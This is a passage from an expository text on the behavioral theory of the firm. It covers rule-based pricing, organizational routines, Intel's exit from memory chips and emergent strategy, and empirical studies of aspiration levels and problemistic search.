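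Some support comes from models built in other ways. Ethiraj and Levinthal describe a 1984 simulation by Cohen, based on linear programming, in which managers who pursued their subunits' goals did better than those who pursued the firm's overall goal. Each decision took fewer preferences into account, which left the firm more options to choose from. They also describe a 1980 study in which Burton and Obel found that firms organized by business outperformed firms organized by function, and by a larger margin when the parts of the technology were nearly separable.

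Winter, Cattani and Dorsch (2007), in *The Value of Moderate Obsession*, replaced the NK landscape with one built from fractal geometry. Each firm moved partly by following local payoffs and partly by heading in its own preferred direction, set in advance. On rugged landscapes, a moderate attachment to that direction was an advantage. Such attachment can keep a firm moving through a dip in payoffs that would turn back a firm considering only the next step.

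Fixed directions represent foresight crudely, but the basic NK model leaves it out entirely. Its payoffs are random, so a firm in the model cannot work out which untried combinations are promising. Managers at a furniture maker, by contrast, can guess that flat-packs suit the parcel post before they try either. The simulations therefore probably exaggerate how often firms get stuck when the links between decisions are obvious, and are a better guide when nobody in the firm has noticed the links.

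## Rules and routines observed in firms

In an NK model, the programmer chooses how the simulated managers search, so learning how real managers search requires observing them. *Observation of a Business Decision* (Cyert, Simon and Trow, 1956) describes a company whose executives were considering whether to use electronic data-processing equipment, then new to business. An observer followed them for several months.

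The company's controller had asked an assistant to keep up with developments in electronics. The assistant wrote to computer makers, talked to salesmen and to other companies that were trying out the machines, and sent the controller memos. In the economists' model, the options and their consequences are known, but these executives had to search for both. They also had to find the problem, since nobody had told them that the company needed a computer. Many of the consequences were hard to express as profit, so the executives satisficed, settling for an option that was good enough.

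Cyert and colleagues did not think all decisions go this way. At one extreme they put repetitive, well-defined problems, such as how many units to make in a batch, which they thought the economists' model described fairly literally. At the other they put rare, ill-defined questions about a firm's whole strategy, where most of the work is search. Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, adds that people turn repeated decisions into routines, which reduces calculation and opportunities for error.

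### Prices in a department store

For *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Cyert and March studied one department of a large department store and wrote its rules as a computer program. The department had a sales target and a target for its average markup, the part of the selling price that covers expenses and profit. It ordered goods in three steps:

1. It planned six months at a time and estimated its sales mainly from the same months of the year before.
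2. Before the season began, it ordered only part of the estimated amount.
3. Once goods were selling, it used the early sales to decide how much more to order.

Suppose the department sold 1,000 pairs of gloves last winter, 200 of them by the end of October. This year it orders 600 in advance. If it has sold 250 by the end of October, it projects 1,250 for the season and orders another 650. The initial estimate can be poor without doing much harm, because the second order corrects for it.

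The pricing rules used only the supplier's price and the type of goods. An article that cost the store $6 shows how they worked:

| Rule | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Standard goods: divide the cost by 0.6 and go to the nearest price ending in 95 cents | $10.00 | $9.95 |
| Imports: divide the cost by 0.5 and go to the nearest standard price | $12.00 | $11.95 |
| First markdown of a standard article: cut the price by a third and go down to the nearest price ending in 85 cents | $6.63 | $5.85 |

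Exclusive goods got the next price up from the standard one, and there were some exceptions, especially for markdowns.

Cyert and March tested the pricing program on a random sample of 197 past invoices. They gave it each article's cost and type, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the store's price to the cent. It predicted 188 prices correctly (95 per cent), along with 56 of 58 special-sale prices and 140 of 159 markdowns (88 per cent).

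Few theories in economics predict anything to the cent, but the result is a little less surprising than it looks, because Cyert and March had found out the department's rules and the test confirmed that its staff followed them. The prices are also consistent with profit maximization. If a one per cent rise in price always reduces a shop's sales by 2.5 per cent, and the supplier's price is its only cost per article, the most profitable price is exactly the cost divided by 0.6. A defender of the textbook firm can say that the buyer behaved as if he knew this, but would also have to assume that demand was equally sensitive to price for every standard article in the department. The program reached the right prices without any information about demand.

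Anyone who applied the department's rules to the same invoice would get the same price, provided they classified the article the same way. The $6 article sold for $9.95 as a standard item and $11.95 as an import. The difference may be justified, for example because customers find it harder to compare the price of an import with prices elsewhere. In a doubtful case, though, two clerks could classify the same $6 article differently and price it $2 apart.

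### Standard operating procedures

Cyert and March used the term standard operating procedures for the rules by which a firm does its work, keeps its records, passes on information and makes its plans. In Augier's description, the firm is a system of these rules, which preserve solutions that have worked well and change mostly when results disappoint.

Many of these procedures help managers avoid uncertainty. Cyert and March thought that managers do this in two ways. They react to recent events instead of forecasting, as the glove buyer does with her second order. They also make the future more predictable by negotiating long contracts with suppliers, agreeing budgets with one another and following the customs of their trade. Dividing by 0.6 was one such custom, and a shop that prices by the same formula as its rivals doesn't need to guess what they will charge.

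Reacting takes less effort than forecasting when mistakes are small and show up quickly. Reacting works badly when a decision takes years to produce results, because by then it is too late to place a second order. Quick reactions to separate targets can also undo each other, as they did for the company that kept switching between high and low prices. For example, a markdown that brings the department's sales up to target lowers its average markup.

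March also contrasted following rules with weighing consequences as ways of choosing, and he and Johan Olsen developed the contrast in *Rediscovering Institutions* (1989). Someone who weighs consequences asks what each option would lead to and how much she would like it, while someone who follows rules asks what kind of situation she is in, what her role is, and what a person in that role does there. A purchasing officer who refuses a cheap offer from her brother's company may never compare the prices, because she follows the rule that purchasing officers don't buy from their relatives.

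People who choose by following the rules of their role can be entirely predictable without ranking outcomes. They can also reverse themselves when they change roles. A finance director may oppose a donation on Monday because finance directors guard the budget, then support it on Tuesday as chairman of the company's charity committee, following the right rule for his role each time.

### Memory and truce

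The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a theory of the firm on routines in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They thought that an organization keeps its knowledge mainly by using it. No one person knows how to run an airline, but a gate agent knows what to do when the last passenger has boarded, and the pilot knows what to do when the gate agent closes the door. The knowledge lasts as long as each of them keeps responding to the other's signals. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't put it into words, so a firm that stops practising a routine may lose it even if it keeps the manual.

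Nelson and Winter also described a routine as a truce. Workers and managers disagree about how hard people should work and who should do the unpleasant jobs, and the routine reflects where things stood when their last dispute stopped. In a factory where operators clean their own machines on Fridays, everyone may know that a cleaning crew would be quicker. But the operators may see any change as the start of an argument about pay, and the managers would accept slightly dirty machines to avoid that argument. This is close to Cyert and March's idea that firms live with unresolved conflicts. It also gives one reason why a poor routine can last when everyone involved knows a better one.

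A competency trap could keep a poor routine going even without conflict. To show that it does, a study would have to find people who have the same interests and still stick to the poor routine.

### A card game

In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994), Michael Cohen, who had earlier helped create the garbage can model, and Paul Bacdayan observed routines forming in the laboratory. They invented a card game in which two people must cooperate without talking.

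Two players use the two, three and four of hearts and clubs. Each player holds one card that the other can't see. The remaining four cards lie on the table, two face up and two face down, and one of the face-up cards is in a place called the Target. The players take turns to swap their card for one on the table or pass. The hand ends when the two of hearts is in the Target. The player who moves first may swap with the Target only if the two cards have the same colour, and the partner only if they have the same number. The players are rewarded as a pair and earn more for finishing in fewer moves.

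If the four of clubs is in the Target, there are two short routes. The colour player can replace it with the two of clubs, which the number player then replaces with the two of hearts. Or the number player can replace it with the four of hearts, which the colour player then replaces with the two of hearts. The better route depends on the deal:

| Colour player holds | Number player holds | Face up on the table | Moves through the two of clubs | Moves through the four of hearts |
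|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of clubs | Two of hearts | Four of hearts | 2 | 5 |
| Two of hearts | Four of hearts | Two of clubs | 4 | 3 |

Cohen and Bacdayan's pairs became faster and more reliable, and they increasingly repeated the same sequences of moves, sometimes when these didn't suit the cards. Egidi and Narduzzo report in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts* that the median pair finished more than a quarter of its hands with one sequence, in which both players first swapped with the face-up card. Pairs that relied more on this sequence tended to use more moves overall. Cohen and Bacdayan argued that people store their parts of a routine in procedural memory, the kind that holds skills such as riding a bicycle. People use such memories almost automatically and find them hard to describe.

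Egidi and Narduzzo then tested whether early experience determines which routine a pair adopts. They trained one group on hands that were easy to finish through the two of clubs, and another on hands that were easy to finish through the four of hearts (or the three of hearts, when the three of clubs was in the Target). Both groups then played the same 27 randomly dealt hands. Of the 120 possible deals of this kind, each route is better in 54, and the two are equally good in the other 12.

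They sorted 58 pairs by how they played those 27 hands:

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Hands played through the two of clubs | Moves per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the two of clubs | 12 | 92% | 6.1 |
| Kept to the four (or three) of hearts | 15 | 14% | 6.0 |
| Used both routes and coordinated well | 11 | 42% | 6.2 |
| One player often gave up a card to help the other | 12 | 60% | 6.6 |
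| Only one player had discovered the other route | 8 | 24% | 6.1 |

The 27 pairs who kept to one route had all learned it in training. On some deals, almost all the pairs from one group took one route, while most pairs from the other group took the other route. The two groups had the same cards, rules and goal, and differed only in the hands they had practised on.

Pairs who kept to one route needed no more moves than pairs who used both. Egidi and Narduzzo explain this by the difficulty of reading a partner's moves. If the colour player swaps with the face-up card, she may want that card herself, or she may be putting one down for her partner. Partners who always take the same route don't have this doubt. Since the players cannot speak, a fixed routine partly takes the place of conversation. Flexible pairs chose better routes but lost the advantage through misunderstandings.

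The experiment shows that a routine can outlast the conditions that suited it even when nobody has a conflicting interest to protect. But this result depended heavily on the lopsided training. In an earlier replication, Egidi had 32 pairs play 40 hands without such training, and most of them switched routes according to the cards they could see, while only a few kept to one route. Firms may often get lopsided training, since most begin with one product and one kind of customer, but the problems they face afterwards are not random, as the players' hands were.

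### Routines that change

Martha Feldman, who studies public management, found by contrast that the routines of a university's student housing office kept changing over the four years she followed them. *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (2000) describes how the staff hired and trained resident assistants, moved students in each autumn and closed the halls each summer. The staff altered these routines when one had not produced what they intended, had created a new problem, or had worked so well that they saw a chance to do more. In 2003, Feldman and Brian Pentland generalized the point by distinguishing people's idea of a routine, such as "how we hire", from each occasion on which people carry it out. No two occasions are quite the same, and a variation that people like may become part of the idea.

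The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The housing staff could discuss what had gone wrong and had a year to plan the next attempt, whereas the card players had to guess without talking, under time pressure. The researchers also defined routines differently. For Egidi and Narduzzo, a pair is strongly routinized only if it plays every hand the same way, so a pair that adapts no longer counts. Feldman treated hiring as the same routine even after its steps had changed. These definitions make it hard for Feldman to find a routine that never changes and for Egidi and Narduzzo to find one that does.

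Changes that people make to a procedure as they use it can also make a firm's decisions inconsistent. Each year's adjustment may be sensible, but nobody compares the result with the procedure of five years ago, so the firm may end up with a new policy that nobody chose.

### When rules collide

Rules make a firm's conduct predictable for its staff, customers and suppliers, and they allow a new employee to do roughly what the last one did. But each rule makes decisions consistent only within the area it covers. For example, a company's credit department may refuse further orders from anyone who is two months late in paying, while its sales department sends a discount voucher to anyone who has not ordered for two months. A customer in financial difficulty can then get the voucher and a refusal in the same week, even though each department treats all customers alike.

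Firms also keep rules after the reasons for them no longer apply. A firm that began ordering parts six weeks ahead because they came by sea may keep doing so after they start coming by air. If the person who knew the reason has left, those who remain can't tell whether the rule still matters, and keeping it may be the cautious choice. But an old rule isn't always worse than current opinion. Under a production rule, Intel, the chip maker, was already moving its factories out of memory chips while its top managers still regarded memory as the company's main business.

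It is hard to say how common these rules and routines are. Simon wrote in 1978 that the case studies of organizational decisions were at "the natural history stage of scientific inquiry". They had produced many facts, almost all consistent with the behavioral theory, but nobody had a tested method for drawing general conclusions from them. Procedures differed between firms, and might differ between situations within one firm. He thought that turning a case into a computer program, as Cyert and March had done, came closest to a method, because researchers could then check whether the program reproduced the decisions. But a program that works for one department of one store may not apply to other stores, which may use different rules. Firms that let researchers in may also not be typical.

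Egidi and Narduzzo point out that a real workplace produces far more information than anyone can record, so researchers select from it according to ideas they already have. Asking the people involved only partly solves this, since the card players could not fully describe the rules they were using. Following a regular rule can also produce irregular behaviour. A pair that always played through the two of clubs made quite different moves from one hand to the next because the cards differed, and someone who watched the moves without seeing the cards would have thought the players erratic.

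The 1956 study also could not have detected a preference reversal, because the executives decided about data-processing equipment under conditions that would never quite recur. Even a long field study may not observe a firm's biggest decisions twice. Cyert and March's store made the same kind of choice every week, but their program checked each price against the rule, not against an earlier price for the same article. *Intraorganizational Decision Processes Influencing the EDP Staff Budget* is another field study of a repeated decision, the pay budget of a data-processing department. Two managers were responsible for proposing the budget, but other managers' decisions influenced theirs, so an observer who followed only those two would have missed part of the reason for the figure they proposed.

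## Intel's exit from memory chips and strategy made from below

A company's biggest decisions can grow out of small ones that its managers repeat every month. The best-known example is the American chip maker Intel, which announced in 1985 that it would stop supplying the memory chips on which it had built its name. By then its factories were making hardly any, although its executives had spent most of the research budget on them until late 1984. One can read this as a company contradicting its own strategy for years, or as managers following a simple rule that produced more consistent decisions than the company's leaders did.

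### How Intel left

In 1970 Intel released the first commercially successful DRAM, a memory chip that holds a computer's working data. A year later one of its engineers invented the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on a single chip, during a project for a Japanese calculator company. DRAMs still brought in most of Intel's sales through the 1970s, while microprocessors sold in many small markets, according to *The Processes of Strategy Development and Implementation* (Christensen and Donovan, 2008).

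Competitors soon learned to make DRAMs too. Intel's share of the market fell from 83 per cent in 1974 to 1.3 per cent in 1984, according to findvalue23's *History*, a newsletter account of the company. Andy Grove, Intel's president at the time, later described each generation of memory chips as a new contest. In his 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive*, quoted by Commoncog, he recalls an analyst who scored the generations like rounds of a boxing match, some of which Intel won.

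Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers. Intel's production schedulers met monthly to divide the wafers its factories could process among its products. Accountants ranked the products by gross margin per wafer, meaning what a wafer's chips sold for minus what they cost to make. The schedulers gave the top product all the wafers it needed to meet the sales department's forecast, then did the same for each product down the list until no wafers were left.

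This example uses invented figures for a factory that processes 1,000 wafers a month to show what happens when the price of one product falls. EPROMs are memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off.

| Product | Wafers needed | Margin per wafer, before | Wafers allotted | Margin per wafer, after | Wafers allotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAMs | 600 | $500 | 600 | $100 | 100 |
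| Microprocessors | 300 | $400 | 300 | $400 | 300 |
| EPROMs | 600 | $300 | 100 | $300 | 600 |

Customers want as many DRAMs as before, and nobody has decided to leave the business, but DRAMs have lost five-sixths of their wafers.

Much the same happened at Intel in the early 1980s, when Japanese competition drove DRAM prices down. Christensen and Donovan write that the schedulers moved capacity from DRAMs to microprocessors month after month, while senior managers kept putting two-thirds of the research and development money into DRAMs. The executives regarded DRAMs as the "technology driver", the product in which Intel had to stay competitive to compete in anything else.

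Robert Burgelman, a Stanford professor who spent twelve years studying the company, wrote in a teaching case, *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (1991), that Intel had historically viewed itself as "the DRAM company". Lécuyer (2019), in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*, used archives and interviews to date the last steps. Put together, these accounts give the following sequence:

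| When | What Intel's leaders said or believed | What Intel did |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Intel was the DRAM company | Sold mostly DRAMs, and a growing number of microprocessors |
| Early 1980s | DRAMs were the technology driver | Spent most research money on DRAMs and gave them ever fewer wafers |
| November 1984 | No announcement yet | Decided not to produce a newly designed DRAM, and stopped investing in the technology |
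| Late 1985 | Intel would stop supplying DRAMs | Moved its engineers to microprocessors |

By 1984 DRAMs made up 5 per cent of Intel's sales according to Lécuyer, and 3 per cent of its volume according to Christensen and Donovan.

In Grove's own account, as quoted by Westside Toastmasters, he asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, one day in 1985 what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said the new chief executive would get Intel out of memories. Grove asked why the two of them shouldn't walk out the door, come back and do it themselves. In his book, Grove credited the production planners and finance staff with having already moved most of the capacity out of memories.

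### Who makes strategy

Joseph Bower of the Harvard Business School had described a similar process in 1970. In his account, people near the customers and machines define a project, middle managers decide whether to back it, and top executives mostly ratify what reaches them. If engineers propose forty projects, middle managers forward five, and executives approve four, then middle managers have rejected thirty-five projects and executives only one.

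Top management still has influence because it sets the rules and rewards that guide middle managers' choices. Christensen and Donovan point out that companies often move promising managers to a new job about every two years. Such a manager has good reason to prefer a project that pays off in eighteen months to a better one that takes five years, whatever the company's long-term plan.

Henry Mintzberg and James Waters named this result "emergent strategy" in 1985. They looked for a company's strategy in the pattern of its decisions. People carry out a deliberate strategy as they intended, while an emergent strategy is a pattern that forms "despite, or in the absence of, intentions", a phrase Christensen and Donovan quote. A purely deliberate strategy is rare because everyone must understand the plan and find that it makes sense from their own position, and nothing outside the company may interfere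 much.

Burgelman applied these ideas to Intel. In "Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation" (1991), he treated a company as a place where projects compete for money and attention somewhat as species compete for food. He called projects "induced" if they fit the official strategy and "autonomous" if they started outside it, as the microprocessor did. If an autonomous project survives, top management may rewrite the strategy to include it. In "Fading Memories" (1994), he argued that middle managers had in effect taken Intel out of DRAMs in 1983 and 1984, and that Moore and Grove endorsed the choice afterwards.

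This process differs from the garbage can model, although nobody plans the outcome in either. Burgelman's *Strategy Is Destiny* attributes the outcome of a garbage can process largely to chance. When projects compete under a stable rule, the outcome depends on the rule.

### Did Intel contradict itself?

Intel's executives called it a memory company while its schedulers filled the factories with other chips. This mismatch isn't a preference reversal, because a slogan isn't a choice. The research budget is better evidence of a reversal, because it reflects how the company chose to spend its money.

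In the invented example, suppose that making a wafer of DRAMs teaches Intel something worth $250 for its other products. After the fall in price, a DRAM wafer is then worth $350 in total, more than an EPROM wafer, so DRAMs should get all 600 wafers they need. If making DRAMs teaches Intel nothing, 100 wafers is right, but it is hard to see why DRAMs should get two-thirds of the research money. The schedulers ranked products as if the lesson were worth nothing, while the executives budgeted as if it were worth a lot. This is local rationality, and it lasted because the two groups never had to agree on what the lesson was worth.

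The executives could defend making few of the current DRAMs, which earned little, while developing the next generation, on the grounds that each generation of memory was a new contest. This defence weakened as Intel's market share shrank. Moore and Grove had evidently stopped believing it by November 1984, when they had a new DRAM ready and chose not to make it.

The schedulers' rule does well on the tests of coherent choice because, like the textbook firm, it ranks all options by one number. Given the forecasts, it also earns the largest margin possible that month, because moving a wafer to a lower-ranked product always reduces that margin. In the example, keeping the old allotment after DRAM prices fell would cost $100,000 a month.

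But the ranking can depend on how accountants allocate overhead. Suppose that the chips on a wafer of product A sell for $1,000 and cost $600 in materials and labour, while those on a wafer of product B sell for $700 and cost $350. If the accountants charge every wafer the same overhead, A earns $50 more than B. If they charge overhead at 30 per cent of sales, A earns $100 and B earns $140. Changing the accounting method would then reverse their order in the schedule.

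The rule can also lead to a competency trap, because the company gets more practice making the products that receive wafers. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change* includes this feedback in a simulation of Burgelman's theory. The microprocessor avoided the trap because it had high margins while it was still a small business.

Lécuyer's account also casts doubt on how far down in the company the decision was made. From the autumn of 1983, when Intel could not meet demand, the heads of component production and factory operations decided to reserve its capacity for the most advanced and profitable chips and have Japanese firms make its oldest products. Moore and Grove supported them. So for at least part of the time when middle managers were supposedly leaving DRAMs on their own, top executives had approved the principle those managers were following.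 The executives backed allocating factory capacity by profit margin while also backing DRAMs as a technology driver in the laboratories, so they contradicted themselves rather than being overruled by their subordinates.

The phrase "from memories to microprocessors" also oversimplifies the move. Lécuyer describes EPROMs, which are also memory chips, as Intel's most profitable line in 1983 and 1984, and puts microprocessors at about a third of sales. Christensen and Donovan say microprocessors were the schedulers' top priority. These accounts can both be right, since microprocessors may have earned the most per wafer while EPROMs earned the most in total.

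The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the second reading. The margin rule kept Intel's production decisions consistent with one another but made them inconsistent with its research, and the company as a whole became consistent only when Moore and Grove cut that research.

### When the filter is wrong

A similar process can undo a strategy that the company should have followed. Christensen and Donovan describe the European arm of a consulting firm that set two goals in 1996. It would drop small clients to concentrate on the world's thousand largest companies, and it would become Europe's leader in e-commerce consulting. By 1999 it had achieved the first goal and its profits had soared, but none of that year's projects involved e-commerce, because very large companies were among the slowest to adopt it. The consultants were doing their jobs by serving the clients they had, but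 as a result the firm abandoned its e-commerce goal without anyone deciding to.

A margin rule like Intel's can do similar damage. 3M required new products to earn fairly high gross margins. Christensen and Donovan think this kept the company in small, high-priced niches and stopped most of its inventions from becoming mass-market businesses. Intel's rule might likewise have denied resources to a promising but cheap new chip.

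Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market is the most disputed case of emergent strategy. In a 1975 report for the British government, the Boston Consulting Group attributed Honda's success mainly to the low costs of making small motorcycles in huge numbers. Richard Pascale interviewed the Honda executives who had run the American launch, and in 1984 he published an account full of chance events, which Christensen and Donovan retell.

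In that story Honda planned to sell Americans large motorcycles for long journeys. In 1959 it sent three employees to Los Angeles, where dealers were reluctant and the engines leaked oil. The three men had brought small Supercubs to get around the city, and they began riding them in the hills for fun. Other people wanted to buy them. When Sears asked to sell the Supercub in its catalogue, the team refused, because the strategy was to sell large motorcycles. They changed their minds only after nearly three years of poor results.

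Honda's lower-level employees held to the official plan and lost sales by doing so. Honda was more consistent than Intel during those years and did worse as a result.

Michael Goold, who had worked on the 1975 report, replied in 1996 that its purpose was to help British manufacturers decide what to do next, not to reconstruct how Honda had come to its strategy. The two accounts are largely compatible. By 1959 Honda was already selling 300,000 Supercubs, so it could make them cheaply whether or not it had planned to sell them in America. After 1964, by Christensen and Donovan's own account, Honda cut prices to increase volume and so lower its costs, much as the consultants had described. Honda may have found its customers by accident and kept them from its competitors because of its scale. The dispute is hard to settle further because Pascale's witnesses were recalling events more than twenty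 years old.

### Witnesses and winners

The Intel case has similar weaknesses. Grove's account and Burgelman's agree, but they are not independent. The two men had done research together since 1989 and taught a course together since 1992, according to Stanford GSB (1996). Grove also wrote the foreword to Burgelman's book, and Intel's managers adopted two of Burgelman's diagrams and gave them nicknames. People who already describe their company in a theory's terms are likely to remember its past in those terms.

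The date of the decision is also uncertain. Grove's conversation with Moore took place in 1985, but Lécuyer dates their decision to give up on new DRAMs to November 1984. The conversation may have been about closing what remained of the business, or Grove may have compressed months of argument into a single scene. Lécuyer's date rests partly on a 1989 talk by Grove and on interviews with Moore.

The rule looks wiser in hindsight than it could have looked at the time. The personal computer market, the main outlet for microprocessors, shrank in 1985 and 1986. Intel had also let other firms make its microprocessors, and some were undercutting it. Intel lost $173 million in 1986, according to Rumelt in *Intel's Fall From Grace*. Leaving DRAMs could not have prevented most of that loss, because they were a small part of sales by then. Lécuyer blames the loss mainly on a price war in EPROMs, which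 began in late 1984 and cut prices by 90 per cent in nine months.

Orders from top management shaped much of what followed. Moore and Grove refused to let other firms make the next microprocessor, the 386, and sued the Japanese firm NEC for copying Intel's microcode, the low-level software inside a processor. They also put a new manager, Craig Barrett, in charge of the factories, and he closed eight of them and laid off nearly 5,000 people. Lécuyer considers the reform of manufacturing necessary for the recovery. Burgelman himself calls Grove's later years as chief executive a rare case of a leader setting a company's direction and getting everyone to follow, though he adds that the success also brought inertia.

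Burgelman also conceded in 1994 that Intel might have been lucky. At first its factories could switch fairly easily from DRAMs to other chips, whereas a steelworks could not easily switch to plastics. He thought an earlier exit might have turned out worse, because the delay kept the company from changing too fast. The simulation in *Revisiting the Theory* suggests that a company that moves money into a new business too early weakens the old one that pays for it, while moving the money too late delays the day when the new business can support itself.

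Researchers study Intel because it became the largest chip maker in the world. A company whose margin rule took it out of a business just before prices recovered would be less well known and less studied. Testing the rule's effect would require comparing chip makers that allotted capacity by margin with chip makers that did not. Most American chip makers left DRAMs in 1985, presumably with a variety of internal rules, so Japanese prices alone may explain Intel's exit. Micron and Texas Instruments stayed, and Micron still makes DRAMs.

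## Company records on goals, search and slack

Testing Cyert and March's theory on many firms requires data that all firms record in much the same way. Accounts and industry statistics give yearly figures for profits, research spending, market shares and new factories, but not the arguments behind the firms' decisions. Researchers have therefore concentrated on a prediction they can test with such figures, that a firm looks for new courses of action mainly when a result falls below its aspiration level.

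A typical study has one row of data, called a firm-year, for each firm in each year, so 200 firms over 15 years give 3,000 rows. Each row contains the firm's result, an estimate of its aspiration level and what it did afterwards, such as raising its research budget. Researchers estimate how well the gap between the result and the aspiration level predicts the action, after allowing for the firm's size, the state of its industry and other influences.

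### Estimating the aspiration level

Companies don't publish their aspiration levels, so researchers calculate them, usually with some version of a formula that Cyert and March proposed:

A(t) = a₁A(t−1) + a₂P(t−1) + a₃C(t−1)

A is the aspiration level, P is the firm's own performance, C is the performance of comparable firms, and t is the year. The three weights add up to 1.

Suppose a retailer hoped for a 10 per cent return on its assets last year and earned 6 per cent, while its rivals earned 8. If the weights on these three figures are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this year's aspiration level is 5 + 1.8 + 1.6, or 8.4 per cent. A return of 8.2 per cent will then disappoint the managers, although it is more than a third higher than last year's. If the retailer goes on earning 8.2 per cent and its rivals 8, the aspiration level falls to 8.26 per cent next year and 8.19 the year after, when a return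 of 8.2 per cent will satisfy the managers.

The retailer therefore looks for improvements in the first two years and stops in the third, although its return is the same each year. An outsider could count this as a preference reversal, since the business hasn't changed. The managers could answer that they have learned from two years of looking that 8.2 per cent is about the best they can do.

Researchers guess at the weights and at which firms are comparable. Blettner, Koliloglu and Lechler, in *Self-Assessment Versus Self-Improvement Motives*, found that most studies use the average or median of the whole industry, often only because other studies do. A family bakery with two shops is then held to the same standard as a national chain.

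### Search after a disappointment

Cyert and March called the search that follows a shortfall problemistic search. People first look for remedies close to the problem and to what they already do, and they look further away only if that fails. They stop at the first remedy they expect to bring the result back to the aspiration level. A hotel with empty rooms might first cut its weekend rates, then try a new booking agency, and consider turning a floor into flats only if both fail.

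A hotel that maximized profit would search for improvements whenever the expected gain exceeded the cost, in good years as well as bad. If a £10,000 survey of its heating would save £30,000, it would pay for the survey even when its rooms were full. It might still change more after a bad year, because a bad result is evidence that its methods are poor. But it would have no special reason to behave differently when its performance was just below its rivals' average than when it was just above.

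Researchers therefore look for a kink, a sudden change of slope at the aspiration level. They split the gap between performance and aspiration into two variables, a shortfall for firms below the level and a surplus for firms above it, and estimate the effect of each separately. A firm that earns 7 per cent against an aspiration level of 8.4 per cent has a shortfall of 1.4 percentage points and a surplus of zero.

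This idea had little evidence behind it for thirty years, according to *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (Greve, 2020). In 1993 Henrich Greve, now a professor at the business school INSEAD, realized that he could test it with figures he had collected on radio stations' market shares and formats for a dissertation on something else. A format is the kind of programme a station broadcasts, such as country music or news. Changing it is risky because the old listeners may leave before new ones arrive.

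In "Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change" (1998), Greve found that the further a station's market share rose above its aspiration level, the less likely it was to change format. Stations below the level were more likely to change, but a large shortfall made little more difference than a small one. These invented figures show the shape:

| Market share, compared with the aspiration level | Chance of changing format that year |
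|---|---|
| 4 points below | 12% |
| 2 points below | 11% |
| Equal | 10% |
| 2 points above | 6% |
| 4 points above | 2% |

The stations above the aspiration level behave as the theory predicts. Those below it are puzzling, because the theory implies that the stations in the most trouble should search hardest. Audia and Greve (2021) offer two explanations in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback*. When results are very poor, managers may shift their attention from the aspiration level to survival, which makes them avoid risks. Or they may interpret the figures in a flattering way to protect their self-image.

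Audia and Greve had earlier found some support for the first explanation among shipbuilders. In *Low Performance, Firm Size, and Factory Expansion in the Shipbuilding Industry* (2006), poor results made small firms less willing to expand their factories but did not have this effect on large firms, which have more to fall back on. *Influence of underperformance duration on firms’ responses to performance feedback*, a study of listed Chinese manufacturers from 2010 to 2019, reports a similar pattern for research spending, which at first rises with the shortfall but falls once it is deep.

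Firms may also search because they have spare money and time, which people use to try things that nobody urgently needs. Greve (2003), in *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, distinguished this slack search from problemistic search. He found that shipbuilders spent less on research when they were performing well relative to their aspiration levels, and more when they had more organizational slack. In his model, managers then decide whether to launch what the researchers have found, and poor performance makes them more willing to take that risk. Greve (2003), in *Investment and the behavioral theory of the firm*, used the same two triggers, performance relative to aspirations and slack, to study how Japanese shipbuilders expanded their production assets.

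The two triggers often work against each other. A firm that does well for several years has less reason to search but more slack to search with.

### How strong the effect is

Researchers have published well over 200 studies of this kind. Several teams have pooled them in meta-analyses, which average the correlations from separate studies and give larger samples more weight. *Unfinished business* (2023) covers 205 studies with a total of 3,386,451 firm-years. Blettner and colleagues covered the 99 studies that compare firms with their peers, a total of 1,799,338 firm-years.

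| Meta-analysis | Below the aspiration level: average correlation | Below: range across settings | Above: average correlation | Above: range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unfinished business* | −0.076 | −0.264 to 0.111 | 0.011 | −0.256 to 0.278 |
| Blettner and colleagues | −0.084 | −0.338 to 0.171 | 0.007 | −0.199 to 0.212 |

Performance below the aspiration level is a negative gap, so a negative correlation in the first column means that firms do more as they fall further behind. The effect is in the predicted direction but small. If half of all firms had a large shortfall and half a small one, and half of all firms made a major change, a correlation of 0.08 between the two would mean that 54 per cent of the firms with a large shortfall made such a change, against 46 per cent of the others. The two averages are not independent evidence, since both meta-analyses draw on the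 same literature and must share many studies.

The ranges show where the true correlation should lie in 95 per cent of settings. All of them include zero, so in some settings firms do less as they fall further behind. Blettner and colleagues estimate that about 99 per cent of the variation between results comes from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, pooled 263 correlations from 156 studies and got averages from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on the type of feedback, response and firm. An earlier version, *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, found stronger evidence for search than for actual change, so disappointed managers may look at alternatives and then keep what they have.

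Above the aspiration level, the average correlation is close to zero because some studies find successful firms doing less and others find them doing more. *Unfinished business* separates the 121 positive correlations from the 104 negative ones and reports that the average of each group is statistically significant. This is weak evidence for two kinds of response, since sorting results by sign will produce a positive group and a negative group even if the differences are accidental.

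The same paper argues that chief executives with long experience in the job respond less to poor results. The correlation below the aspiration level was −0.059 in studies that recorded such experience and −0.110 in studies that did not. But the executives in the studies that recorded experience did not necessarily have more of it, and the two sets of studies may differ in many other ways.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from which rivals firms are compared with. Blettner and colleagues found that firms did more as they fell further behind similar firms (−0.098), but that falling behind the industry's best performers made no difference (−0.001). Firms that outperformed similar firms did slightly less as their lead grew (−0.046), while firms that outperformed the best did more (0.104). The 0.104 figure comes from only three correlations. Comparing every firm with the industry average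 may mix these responses.

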